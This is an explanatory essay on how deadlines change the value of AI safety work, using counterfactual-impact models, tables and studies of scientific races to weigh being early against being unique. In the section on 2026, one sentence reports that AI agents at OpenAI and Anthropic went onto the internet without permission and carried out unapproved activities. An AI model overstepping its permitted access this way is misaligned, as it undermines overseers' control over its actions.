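# AI safety projects with deadlines, and why being early can matter more than being unique

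## What counts as making a difference when others are working on the same thing

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and political work, such as drafting rules for the companies that train models. Much of this work is useful whenever someone finishes it, but some is useful only if it is ready for a particular event, such as a model's release, a vote in a legislature or the adoption of a technical standard. People choosing projects often ask whether somebody else would do the work anyway, and look elsewhere if the answer is yes. When a project has a deadline, it can also matter whether the other person would finish in time.

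In a hypothetical case, a company will release a new model in five months. A small team could spend four of those months building tests for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Two other groups will probably build similar tests, one in about a year and the other in about two. The team also has a less urgent idea that nobody else seems likely to pursue.

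With four months of work, the team could have tests ready before the company makes its decision in month five, when nobody else's will exist. The usual advice still favours the second idea, because the tests will exist by next year whatever the team does. But if the model has the capability and the company does not know it, tests that arrive in month twelve will reveal it only after the public has had the model for seven months.

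These two lines of reasoning rest on different descriptions of what happens without the team. In one, the tests turn up anyway. In the other, the company releases a model that nobody has tested for the capability. Both descriptions are true, which is why it helps to keep four terms apart:

- *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a project goes ahead and what would have happened without it. If the tests lead the company to fix a fault that it would otherwise have shipped, the team's impact is the harm that the fix prevents.
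- *Replaceability* is the extent to which others would do the same work if you did not. The tests are highly replaceable in the long run, since two other groups expect to build them.
- *Speed-up* is the time by which a project brings forward a result that would have come anyway. Tests in month four instead of month twelve are a speed-up of eight months.
- *Neglectedness* is how little work a problem is already receiving, or will receive, from others. A problem with three teams on it is less neglected than a problem with none.

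Replaceability is only one input to counterfactual impact. *Counterfactual reasoning* treats it as a heuristic within the broader practice of comparing an action with its alternatives. That reference entry is on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money). Neglectedness is different because it describes a problem rather than a particular piece of work. For example, a dozen groups may be testing models for hacking ability while none plans to test the one model due out in month five.

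### Subtracting what others would have done

The habit of asking what others would do comes largely from effective altruists' writing on careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate, Sophie, who takes a charity job in the developing world and saves ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if Sophie had turned hers down, the charity would have hired someone else, perhaps slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine. Sophie therefore saves only one more life a week than would have been saved without her. MacAskill used this as one of several arguments that she would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away much of the salary, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated little.

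The same subtraction leaves the team with almost no contribution from the tests. But the example assumes that the charity fills the vacancy at once, so the replacement saves nine people in the same weeks in which Sophie would have saved ten. If the post would otherwise have stood empty for a year, Sophie would have saved about 520 people whom no later hire could save, however good. The groups that will build similar tests next year are in the same position as that later hire.

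Even without deadlines, the replaceability argument is weaker than its early users thought. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is a retraction and apology by 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that had helped to spread the idea. Accounting for what a replacement would have done shows that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who misses out is also free to do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' evidence that hiring is difficult comes mostly from organisations' own reports, so it does not justify reducing every estimate of impact by a standard amount. 80,000 Hours advises people to research their particular case or rely on other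 considerations, such as personal fit.

Someone else is probably less certain to take on a project than to fill a job, because a vacant job has an employer who wants to fill it. At best, another group plans to build a given set of tests next year, and it may lose its funding or its lead engineer before it starts.

A person's impact also depends on what their replacement would otherwise have been doing. *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012) gives the name "Simple Analysis" to comparing a person with one hypothetical replacement, and criticises it because replacements come in chains. Whoever takes Sophie's job leaves another job open, someone else fills that one, and so on. Todd's "Sophisticated Analysis" includes each step. For the tests, the chain includes the two other groups. If they hear in time that the team has finished, they can spend the following year on something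 else, and the value of that work counts towards the team's impact. If they do not hear, they build the tests a second and third time, and the team has less impact.

Nobody can follow such a chain very far. One shortcut comes from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with a marginal player the team could easily call up, rather than with the teammate who would take his place. The equivalent here is to compare the tests with the weakest project in the field that would still get money and staff, on the theory that this is the project that drops out once everyone has moved. The shortcut is useful because people often have a fair idea of what a marginal project looks like. But the answer depends on whether the field is all of AI safety or only model testing, and the shortcut assumes that people move between projects instantly, when very little of this movement happens within five months.

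All of these methods approximate a comparison between the whole world with the project and the whole world without it. In practice, what would happen without the project also depends on what people say they will do. In *Forget replaceability for community projects*, Cotton-Barratt (2021) accepted that asking what would happen otherwise is an important insight, but argued that it works cleanly only if the rest of the world does not respond to you. His example is two donors who both think highly of one organisation but disagree about the next best use of money. Each would like the other to pay, so each has a reason to hold back and look unwilling. The organisation may end up short of money that both were prepared to give.

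Research teams can fall into the same trap without any strategy at all. Three groups each notice that two others could build the tests, each concludes that its own work is replaceable, and month five arrives with no tests. (Dividing the credit once several teams have contributed is a further difficulty, separate from deciding whether to start.)

### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) describes a more recent method that takes time into account. It starts with "features" of the world that contribute to its value. A feature can be almost anything, such as a particular headache, the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards or the future existence of civilisation. A feature's significance is its average value per unit of time, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its contingency is how far its value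 depends on the decision in question. MacAskill usually interprets contingency as the share of the feature's lifetime that would not have happened otherwise.

On this reading, a speed-up is a case of partial contingency. *Visualizations of the significance-persistence-contingency framework* gives the example of two improvements, A and B, that are equally valuable and equally lasting. Both will happen anyway, A in the next period and B in the one after. Someone who can bring about only one of them today should choose B, because it would arrive two periods early rather than one, and in this case the value of acting early is proportional to the time gained.

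The same reasoning applies to the tests. Suppose they stay useful for five years after the team finishes, until newer models outgrow them, and another group finishes its own version eight months after the team. The team's work then makes a difference for those eight months, about 13 per cent of the tests' useful life, because the other group's version would have covered the rest. That looks poor compared with an idea that nobody else will pursue.

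The average of 13 per cent would be about right if the tests did the same amount of good in every month of the five years. But if they do most of their good by informing one decision in month five, most of their value falls inside the eight months when only the team can supply them, and the share of time is a bad guide to the share of value. We can fix this by changing the feature from "tests for this capability exist", which others will bring about soon enough, to "the company had test results when it decided on this release". Nobody can bring that about in month twelve, so it is almost entirely contingent on the team.

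MacAskill and colleagues allow for this sort of adjustment. They offer the framework as an aid to estimating value against a counterfactual, not as the final word, and say that other variations may suit some situations better. But the adjustment is easy to abuse. Any project becomes irreplaceable if its description includes its own completion date, since nobody else will produce the same tests on that exact day. Including the date is fair only if someone with the power to act would act differently with the result in hand by then, and could not do so nearly as well later.

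MacAskill and colleagues also indicate how to combine their framework with the older one that effective altruists use to compare whole problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Judging neglectedness by counting the teams at work today leaves out the same thing as the average does. With three teams on a problem, the result may be assured, or all three may finish in the year after the decision.

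### Why the question is pressing in 2026

When hardly anyone worked on AI safety, a project that one person passed up would usually not be done by anyone else, so there was seldom any need to ask whether others would do it in time. The field is still small next to the industry it studies. In 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*. Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the figure was too low but did not supply a better one, and xAI did not reply. The count also leaves out non-profits, universities and government institutes, so the whole field is larger.

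AI safety is also attracting newcomers quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Not every applicant becomes a researcher, and MATS now rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does, but the applications show how many people are looking for a project. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes an expected wave of American philanthropy, and an initiative at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving called Project Tailwind, that could pay for much more ambitious safety work in the West. Independent safety work in China has almost no money, so a project that is easy to replace in London or San Francisco may have no replacement in Beijing.

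None of these figures measures how often two teams have the same idea. The field's growth suggests that someone else is now working on or near most good ideas in Western AI safety. This inference is plausible because the newcomers read the same papers and apply to many of the same funders.

The decisions that safety work is supposed to inform come at short notice. Leading companies release new models several times a year, and politics can move even faster. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission and carried out unapproved activities. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), his resignation prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and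 the heads of other AI companies to call for a slowdown.

Lawmakers who had shown little interest began asking for briefings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer Zvi relays an account by Nate Soares, who has long campaigned on extinction risk from AI. Soares describes a meeting in Washington with one representative that grew as about six members of Congress came through with basic questions, including "What do we do?" This is a single anecdote, and both men want governments to act. But Zvi also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI rose as much among voters' concerns in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Interest like this may fade before a group that starts drafting in response to it has anything to give lawmakers.

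The claim to test is therefore that when a decision has a date, finishing a piece of work in time may provide most of its value, even if someone was certain to do that work eventually. This can fail in several ways. The company may release its model unchanged whatever the tests show. One of the other groups may be closer to finishing than it appears. Another release may follow in a few months, and next year's tests would do nearly as well for that one. The team may also need six months instead of four, and so miss the release after giving up the idea that nobody else was going to pursue.

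## How a deadline changes the value of finishing first

The value of a project with a deadline depends on when the team would finish, when others would finish, and when the company will decide.

### The calculation

Let v(t) be the value of a result that first becomes available at time t. Call the team's finishing date A and the others' date B. If the team goes ahead, the tests exist from A or B, whichever is earlier. If it does something else, they exist from B. The team's counterfactual impact is the difference between these, averaged over all the dates that A and B might turn out to be:

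```
impact = average of [ v(earlier of A and B) − v(B) ]
```

If the others finish first, both terms are v(B), so the team adds nothing. If the team finishes first, it adds v(A) − v(B), the value the world would have lost by waiting for the others.

A hard deadline is a date after which a result has none of the value it was meant to have. Suppose the tests are worth V if they are ready by the deadline D and nothing afterwards. If the others meet the deadline, the company has its tests with or without the team. If both miss it, the company has none either way. The team makes a difference only when it is on time and the others are late, and then the difference is the whole of V:

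```
impact = V × probability that (A is by D, and B is after D)
```

Suppose V is 100, which already allows for the chance that the company ignores the results. For example, V is 100 if a fault would do 1,000 units of harm and there is a one in ten chance that the tests lead the company to fix it. Suppose also that the team will finish in month 5 and the company will release its model in month 6, slightly later than in the original story.

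The example replaces the two other groups with a single uncertain finishing date, which follows an exponential distribution with an average of 12 months. As long as the others have not finished, their chance of finishing in the next month stays the same. They are certain to finish eventually, and the chance that they are still working after t months is e^(−t/12). Economists often model research races this way. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) does so for a patent race, and considers a version with an outside deadline after which an invention earns no reward.

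The chance that the others are still working after month 6 is e^(−0.5), or 60.7 per cent. The team is certain to be on time, so its impact is 60.7. If the company releases the model in month 4 instead, the impact is 0, even though neither group has changed its plans.

The expected speed-up is 7.9 months in both cases, but it is worth 60.7 with one release date and nothing with the other. When the team finishes in month 5, there is a 65.9 per cent chance that the others are still working. If they are, they need another 12 months on average, because the expected time remaining in an exponential process stays the same however long it has been running. Multiplying the 12 months by that chance gives 7.9 months.

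The podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) describes a "replaceability factor", which is a person's actual impact divided by their apparent impact. Sophie, the charity worker in MacAskill's example, has a factor of 10 per cent. For a release in month 6, the factor is 60.7 per cent, because the company's decision depends on whether others finish the tests by then, and the chance of that is 39.3 per cent. The usual discount for replaceability instead uses the chance that the others ever finish, which is 100 per cent, and so wrongly gives a factor and an impact of zero.

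80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A safety team can similarly ask the other groups when they expect to finish, though their answers may be unreliable. If their average time to finish is 3 months instead of 12, the chance that they miss a release in month 6 falls to 13.5 per cent, and the team's impact falls to 13.5.

The team may also be late. If its probability of being on time is 0.7, independent of how the others do, its impact falls from 60.7 to 42.5. Independence is a generous assumption. If the most likely reason for delay is that the company gives outsiders access to the model too late, that would hold up everyone. In the worst case, the team is late only when the others are late too, and its impact is 30.7.

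Once a team can meet the deadline, more time mostly helps the others. With the original average of 12 months, the impact is 65.9 if the release comes right after the team finishes in month 5, 36.8 if it comes in month 12, and 13.5 if it comes in month 24. But a team that is unsure when it will finish gains from a later deadline. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) points out that any chance of success by an early date also counts towards every later one. The argument from deadlines is therefore strongest when the team has just enough time and the others do not.

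A deadline doesn't make winning a race valuable for its own sake. Whitmeyer finds that firms competing to make a discovery put in more effort than a planner would choose, and that breakthroughs arrive inefficiently quickly. The winning firm gets the whole prize even if its rival was a week behind, while the planner values only having the discovery a week sooner. Academic credit works much the same way, so a team's eagerness to publish first is poor evidence that anyone needs the result by then.

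### When a late result still has value

Few real deadlines are as strict as the one in the example. A company can withdraw or patch a model after release, and tests finished too late for one model may still work on the next. A *soft deadline* is a date after which a result loses part of its value, at once or gradually. To model one, we can keep the same team and the same others and change only v(t).

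| How the value changes with time | Impact if release is in month 6 | Impact if release is in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline: 100 until release, then 0 | 60.7 | 0 |
| Soft deadline: 100 until release, then 40 for good | 36.4 | 0 |
| Soft deadline: 100 until release, then 10 less each month until it reaches 0 | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Steady loss: 5 less for each month of delay, until month 60 | 39 | 39 |
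| Recurring deadline: a similar release six months later, each worth 100 | 97.4 | 43.5 |

The impact in the second row is zero, even though tests that miss the release are still worth 40, perhaps because the company can use them to write a patch. The others' tests will also be worth 40 whenever they arrive, so the team adds nothing by finishing before them.

In the third row, the late team does slightly better than the punctual one. After a release in month 4, the value of the tests falls every month, and the team's tests in month 5 prevent most of that loss. If the company can still undo more of the damage in month 5 than in month 15, hurrying is worthwhile even after the release. In general, the value of finishing first depends on how much v(t) falls between the team's date and the others' date.

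Delaying research usually causes a steady loss of value. Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on valuing research problems of unknown difficulty, notes that solving a problem usually brings a continuing stream of benefits. If you don't do the work, somebody else generally does it later. His exception is a cipher that protects a single message, when nobody expects to use the method for breaking it again. He says this case needs a simpler model. Tests for a single release are closer to the cipher than to research with continuing benefits.

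When a solution brings a stream of benefits, the speed-up is the right thing to measure. Cotton-Barratt estimates that an extra dollar spent on nuclear fusion research would bring society about $22. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on this research, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of finding one by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. In this estimate, the extra dollar creates value only by bringing the solution forward, and there is no particular date by which fusion has to be ready. The inputs are rough guesses, and he offers the method for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

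Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, uses the same idea to decide how quickly to develop a weapon. An earlier model by the economist Richard Nelson had assumed that each month's delay to a fighter aircraft cost the air force $1 million. Scherer objected that a late project loses the benefits it would have provided during the delay. He chooses the completion date that maximises the time-discounted benefits from then until some horizon, minus a development cost that rises as the date moves earlier. Weapons are an odd example of a steady stream of benefits, since an army needs them badly in a war and hardly at all otherwise. Scherer and his co-author Peck had averaged out this variation by using the probability of combat. If a war is equally likely in any month, each month of delay loses the same expected benefit, and there is a hard deadline only once someone knows when the war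 will start.

In a picture, the gain from a speed-up is a strip between two curves. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measures a change by the area between the old curve and the new one. In the fourth row of the table, the strip is 5 units high and about 7.9 months wide. (The result is 39 and not quite 40 because of the small chance that the others have still not finished by month 60, when newer models make the tests useless.)

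Finishing early adds useful time only if the end date stays fixed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* argues that bringing civilisation's progress forward by a year adds nothing lasting if the end also comes a year sooner. Similarly, if companies start training their models to pass a set of tests as soon as it is published, the tests may stop being useful a fixed time after publication. Publishing them eight months early then adds eight useful months at the start and removes eight at the end. The early months may still be worth more if they include a decision that the later ones don't.

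The last row of the table is the most favourable to a slow team. Tests that arrive in month 5 are too late for a release in month 4 but ready for the next one in month 10, when there is a 43.5 per cent chance that nobody else will have any. If releases are closer together and each matters less, the sum approaches the steady loss in the row above. This is a serious objection to treating every release as an emergency. The objection is weaker if the first release does damage that a later one cannot repair, for example because the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and cannot take them back.

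The loss from delay can also stay small for a long time and then grow sharply. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month takeoff, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge gained at any point reduces the danger at every later level of capability, so the value of a safety finding is proportional to the danger still ahead when it arrives. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A finding that comes 15 months into the takeoff has lost only about a quarter of its value, but it would lose the rest if it came three months later. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario and assumes the three-quarters share, so the model is not evidence that the real schedule has this shape. If it does, people who are used to delays doing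 little harm will have little warning before the harm increases.

### Early or late, unique or duplicated

The table below shows four cases, depending on whether others would do the work and whether the team's version will be ready in time. "Duplicated" means that the others will certainly build the tests, in 12 months on average, and "unique" means that nobody else ever will. The team again finishes in month 5, so it is "early" for a release in month 6 and "late" for one in month 4.

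| | Impact with a hard deadline | Impact with a steady loss of 5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Early and unique | 100 | 275 |
| Early and duplicated | 60.7 | 39 |
| Late and unique | 0 | 275 |
| Late and duplicated | 0 | 39 |

With a hard deadline, the early duplicated project has an impact of 60.7 and the late unique project has none. An analysis of a bill is useless for a vote if it reaches lawmakers the day after, even if it is the only one. With a steady loss, the unique project is instead worth seven times as much as the duplicated one, and the release date makes no difference.

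People who prefer unique work have the steady loss in mind, often without saying so. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers to draw inspiration from discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because a discovery that someone else would have made soon afterwards probably had little counterfactual impact. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* makes the same point with oxygen. Scheele discovered it in 1772 and Priestley independently in 1774, so the world gained relatively little from Scheele's discovery, however important oxygen is.

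This seems right for oxygen, because chemists have used the discovery for two and a half centuries and two extra years at the start are a small part of that. With a hard deadline, the length of the gap is a poor guide to impact. Suppose a team will finish its tests in month 5, a rival will certainly finish in month 7, and the company releases its model in month 6. The team is only two months ahead, about as close as independent discoveries get, but its impact is the full 100. If the company released the model in month 4, the team would have no impact on that release, even if it were ten years ahead of its rival.

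The oxygen post also treats the second discoverer's time as partly wasted. One of the replies disagrees, on the grounds that people who have nearly made a discovery themselves understand it at once and can build on it. Groups that have half-built their own tests could likewise check the team's results before the company acts on them. This softens the case against duplication a little, though it depends on the groups talking to each other. (Using a second team as insurance is a different reason for duplication.)

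### The people whose work is no longer needed

The calculation so far counts only the tests, not what the others do with the time the team saves them. In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra research money brings the solution forward and also frees the money that would have finished the job later. He suggests counting the freed money at less than full value, perhaps 80 per cent, if the people who hold it would spend it less well than you would.

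In the example, the others save an average of 7.9 months of work if they hear about the tests immediately and would otherwise have worked until they finished. If a month of their time is worth 3 units in its next best use, the saving at 80 per cent is worth about 19 units, which raises the team's impact from 60.7 to nearly 80. It also gives the late team in the hard-deadline case an impact of 19 instead of the 0 shown in the table.

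In the podcast, Todd treats doing the work and freeing a replacement as benefits that balance each other out, since taking a job that nobody else would have filled frees nobody. With a deadline, a team can provide both. If others would have finished the tests too late, the team supplies them in time and also saves the others from building them.

The saving is often smaller than 19, however. If the deadline is hard, groups that miss it have little reason to carry on. If the team finishes in month 5, others who would have given up in month 6 save at most a month, and less than three weeks on average. If a release comes in month 4 and the team finishes after it, they save nothing because they have already stopped. The time saved is also worth little if they have nothing else useful to do. Koehler raises this with Todd by imagining a world with only a hundred openings for great work, where the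 person who loses the hundredth has nowhere to go. Todd agrees that this would make people more replaceable, but replies that anyone can at least earn money and donate some of it. Cotton-Barratt expects that displaced resources will rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two, and will matter most when a solution is likely to come soon.

The calculation assumes that the others carry on until the team has finished. Cotton-Barratt calls the equivalent assumption about money "unresponsive funding". If the others stop as soon as the team starts, the company depends entirely on the team. With an on-time probability of 0.7, the team replaces a 39.3 per cent chance of having tests with a 70 per cent chance, and its impact is 30.7 instead of 42.5. If the others would have taken 3 months on average, they had an 86.5 per cent chance of being on time, and the team has made things worse by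 16.5. A team that announces a project too confidently can therefore do harm by leading others to stop, even if the project goes fairly well.

### What the team gives up

The team could instead spend its time on its less urgent idea, which nobody else will pursue. Suppose this would also take five months and then produce 2 units of value a month until month 60. If the team starts now, it will finish in month 5, and the idea will produce 110 units in total. That is well above the 60.7 from the tests, so if the team can only ever do one of the two, it should choose the idea.

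But the idea can wait. If the team builds the tests first, it finishes the idea in month 10 and still gets 100 from it, for a total of 160.7. If it starts with the idea, it gets 110 from the idea and nothing from the tests, which miss the release. Building the tests first delays the idea by five months and loses only 10 of its 110, so a project with a deadline can be the right one to do first even if it is less valuable.

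This depends on the team being able to come back to the idea. If its grant lasts only five months, or its best engineer is about to leave, the team has to choose between 60.7 and 110. Hiring a second team for the tests would avoid the problem, but there may be no time to find one. As Todd says, money and skilled people are harder to exchange for each other when time is short.

Even a team that can do both the tests and the idea should sometimes start with the idea. If the team's on-time probability is 0.7 and the others' average is 3 months, the tests have an impact of only 9.5, slightly less than the 10 it would lose by delaying the idea five months. A field with many deadlines will also usually have another one coming. Each five-month delay may look reasonable next to whatever is urgent, but after eleven of them the team will have lost the idea's whole impact of 110.

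## Estimating when others would finish

The calculation so far uses a single finishing date for the two other groups, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 12 months. This distribution is convenient, but it makes the first month the most likely one, even though a group that hasn't yet hired an engineer has almost no chance of finishing then. It also assumes that the others will finish eventually, and some projects never do. A more careful approach is to consider each possible source of the tests separately and then combine the estimates.

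*Others' finishing time* is the uncertain date when someone else would deliver an equivalent result. For the tests, "equivalent" means good enough for the company to use in the same decision, which is stricter than being on the same topic. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races between teams of biologists partly because two such teams often answer exactly the same question. They contrast this with economics, where many papers estimate how the minimum wage affects employment, but the methods and settings differ so much that the first paper doesn't make the next one redundant. Tests for hacking ability are probably more like the minimum wage papers. If another group tests whether models can break into websites, its results may not help a company worried about power stations.

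### Combining the possible sources

Knowing how far a team has got helps in estimating when it will finish, but an early lead can disappear. In one race Hill and Stein describe, scientists at Leiden University collected their x-ray data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team still finished a week before Leiden, in March 2013, and its result became public two months earlier. Getting from data to a finished structure usually takes one to two years in this field, so a later team has time to overtake. The usual timing also helps rule out some rivals, since a team that has only just collected its data probably won't finish within six months. Safety researchers could make similar estimates from how long earlier sets of tests took to finish after the first working version.

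Announced funding is weaker evidence about timing. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer. A group with a new grant will probably do the work at some point, but it still has to hire people and get access to models. The announcement should therefore greatly raise the estimated chance that the group finishes within two years, but only slightly raise the estimated chance that it finishes by month 6.

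Before estimating when others will finish a project, it is worth checking whether someone already has, though finished work can be hard to find. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind have restricted what their staff can publish, so the company releasing a model may already have tests it hasn't published. Others may have finished years ago in a field that safety researchers don't read. Academics in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally, keep reinventing existing methods.

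A stranger may also have the same idea. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes the view that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention. It helps to ask which of these was missing until recently. If a company has just given outsiders access to a model, several groups can start on the same day. If everything needed has been available for years and nobody has done the project, the idea may be harder to think of than it looks. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* gives the example of a 2017 paper on why we see no aliens. It put probability distributions instead of single guesses into a well-known equation, which the contributor thinks anyone could have done in the 2000s.

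Some groups will also give up. Hill and Stein can measure some of this because biologists upload finished structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whether or not they publish a paper. About a quarter of the structures outside races never led to a paper. Those scientists had already done most of the work, so the share of all started projects that fail is presumably higher. If there is a one in four chance that the others abandon the tests, their chance of finishing by month 6 falls from 39.3 to 29.5 per cent, and the impact of a team that is certain to be on time rises from 60.7 to 70.5.

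With made-up but plausible numbers, the full estimate might look like this:

| Possible source | Chance of usable tests by month 6 |
|---|---|
| A group with a working prototype | 24% (30% if it carries on, with an 80% chance that it does) |
| A group with a new grant and no staff | 4% |
| Anyone else, including the company's own staff | 10% |

The chance that all of them miss the release is 0.76 × 0.96 × 0.90, or 65.7 per cent. This treats their delays as independent, so the true figure is higher if one problem could delay everyone. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with the prototype. If the team calls that group and learns that it has an 80 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that everyone misses the release falls to 17.3 per cent, and the team should probably do something else.

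### How far apart discoverers finish

People who think most research is replaceable often cite multiple discovery, in which several people find the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*.

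Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that most of the discoveries on the list were made independently by different people within the same decade. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives three closer examples from chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, in which the discoverers were within about a month of each other. A team with a deadline in month 6 needs to know whether its own project resembles these closer cases, because a rival who finishes within a decade could finish before the deadline or years after it.

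The list is also a biased sample. It includes a discovery only if at least two people finished, and there is no matching count of discoveries that only one person made. Long gaps are scarce because people can't independently make a discovery they have already heard about. A rival who was ten years behind would usually have read the result before finishing, so the gaps on the list are probably shorter than the delay there would have been without the first discoverer. The list also misses close races, because a rival who was three weeks behind may have given up after hearing the news and left no record.

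Later researchers have looked for races in less selective records. According to Hill and Stein, Thompson and Kuhn identified patent races from applications that examiners rejected for lack of novelty, and Bikard looked for pairs of similar papers that scientists often cite together. Bikard's method misses a race if the loser never publishes or if nearly everyone cites only the winner.

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* collects candidates for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912, about five decades before geologists accepted plate tectonics. Another is Barbara McClintock's finding in the 1940s that some genes change position, which most geneticists dismissed until the 1960s and 1970s. Other famous breakthroughs were less counterfactual. Einstein thought special relativity was "ripe for discovery in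 1905", though other physicists seem to have been much further from discovering general relativity. Watson and Crick believed that their competitors were only months, or perhaps a year, behind them in finding the structure of DNA.

One contributor points out that it is hard to verify that a discovery had no rivals. If other scientists accept a result quickly, anyone close behind stops, and nobody learns how close they were. The best evidence that a discovery had no rivals is that everyone ignored it for a long time, as happened with Mendel's laws of heredity. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, and Mendel's work seems to have made little difference in the meantime. So the discoveries we can most confidently call unique often had little effect at the time.

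All this makes it likely that someone else will have the same good idea within some years if its ingredients are widely available, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next six months.

### What the second team loses

The Protein Data Bank provides much more precise evidence, but only for one field. Journals require scientists to upload a protein's structure before they publish, and the archive hides it until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same protein before either result is public, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects, and compared the winner and loser of each. Luck largely decided who won. Teams from top universities won slightly more often, and Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences.

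Losing such a race, which scientists call getting scooped, does less damage on average than many of them fear. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years than the winning ones, which left them with 44 per cent of the pair's total. They were 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published at all. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey expected that being scooped would lose them 59 per cent of their citations. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the people contacted replied, and the worried ones may have been more likely to. Even so, asking rivals how far they have got is a better way to estimate when they will finish than relying on fear of them.

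The second team usually has a reason to finish because it still keeps much of the reward, so the world usually gets the result from somebody, though it may get it late. In the races Hill and Stein studied, the loser's structure became public an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's, even though both teams had finished their research before either knew about the other. A model release could easily fall in that gap. The figure isn't an estimate of how far apart rival teams usually are, because Hill and Stein left out races closer than two weeks and the archive makes every structure public within a year of its upload.

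The 5 per cent figure also underestimates how often teams compete, because it includes only cases where both teams were about to publish. In a wider sample, Hill and Stein found 1,778 projects whose teams lost after collecting data but before uploading a structure, and 979 whose teams lost after uploading one.

### How others react to a new team

Scientists who hear about a rival's result before finishing their own can still change their plans. In the wider sample, those who carried on spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than scientists who heard too late to change anything. They tended to include more proteins and write more about what the proteins do. They were also more likely to use a technique that takes a similar known structure as a template, which suggests they were building on the winner's work. On average, their results appeared 2.13 years after the winner's. These figures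 cover only the scientists who finished, so they can't show how many gave up.

Others may hurry if they are in a race. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months faster than those working on less important proteins, with worse results. This compares different projects, so it doesn't show how much any one team speeds up when a rival appears. Others may also stay away from a project they know someone else has started. An honour system encouraged this when the study of protein structures was a small field, but it broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. AI safety is still small enough for a similar courtesy to operate in places.

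To see how much these reactions matter, suppose the team has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time and the release is in month 6. The others take 12 months on average, so without the team the chance of having tests in time is 39.3 per cent. The sizes of the reactions below are assumptions.

| What the others do | Chance of tests by month 6 | Team's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 81.8% | 42.5 |
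| Stop | 70% | 30.7 |
| Join the team, raising its on-time probability to 0.85 | 85% | 45.7 |
| Speed up, to an average of 8 months | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Copy the team's early designs, cutting their average to 4 months | 93.3% | 54 |
| Broaden their project, raising their average to 24 months | 76.6% | 37.3 |

Copying is the best outcome because the team's work is then useful even if the team finishes late. So a team that mainly wants the company to have tests should consider publishing its half-finished designs, although wanting credit is a reason to hide them.

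In the second row, having any tests by the deadline depends on one team. If that team has only a 30 per cent chance of being on time, its announcement lowers the chance of having tests from 39.3 to 30 per cent. The other teams stop because they believe it will handle the problem, and stopping would usually be a sensible way to save time.

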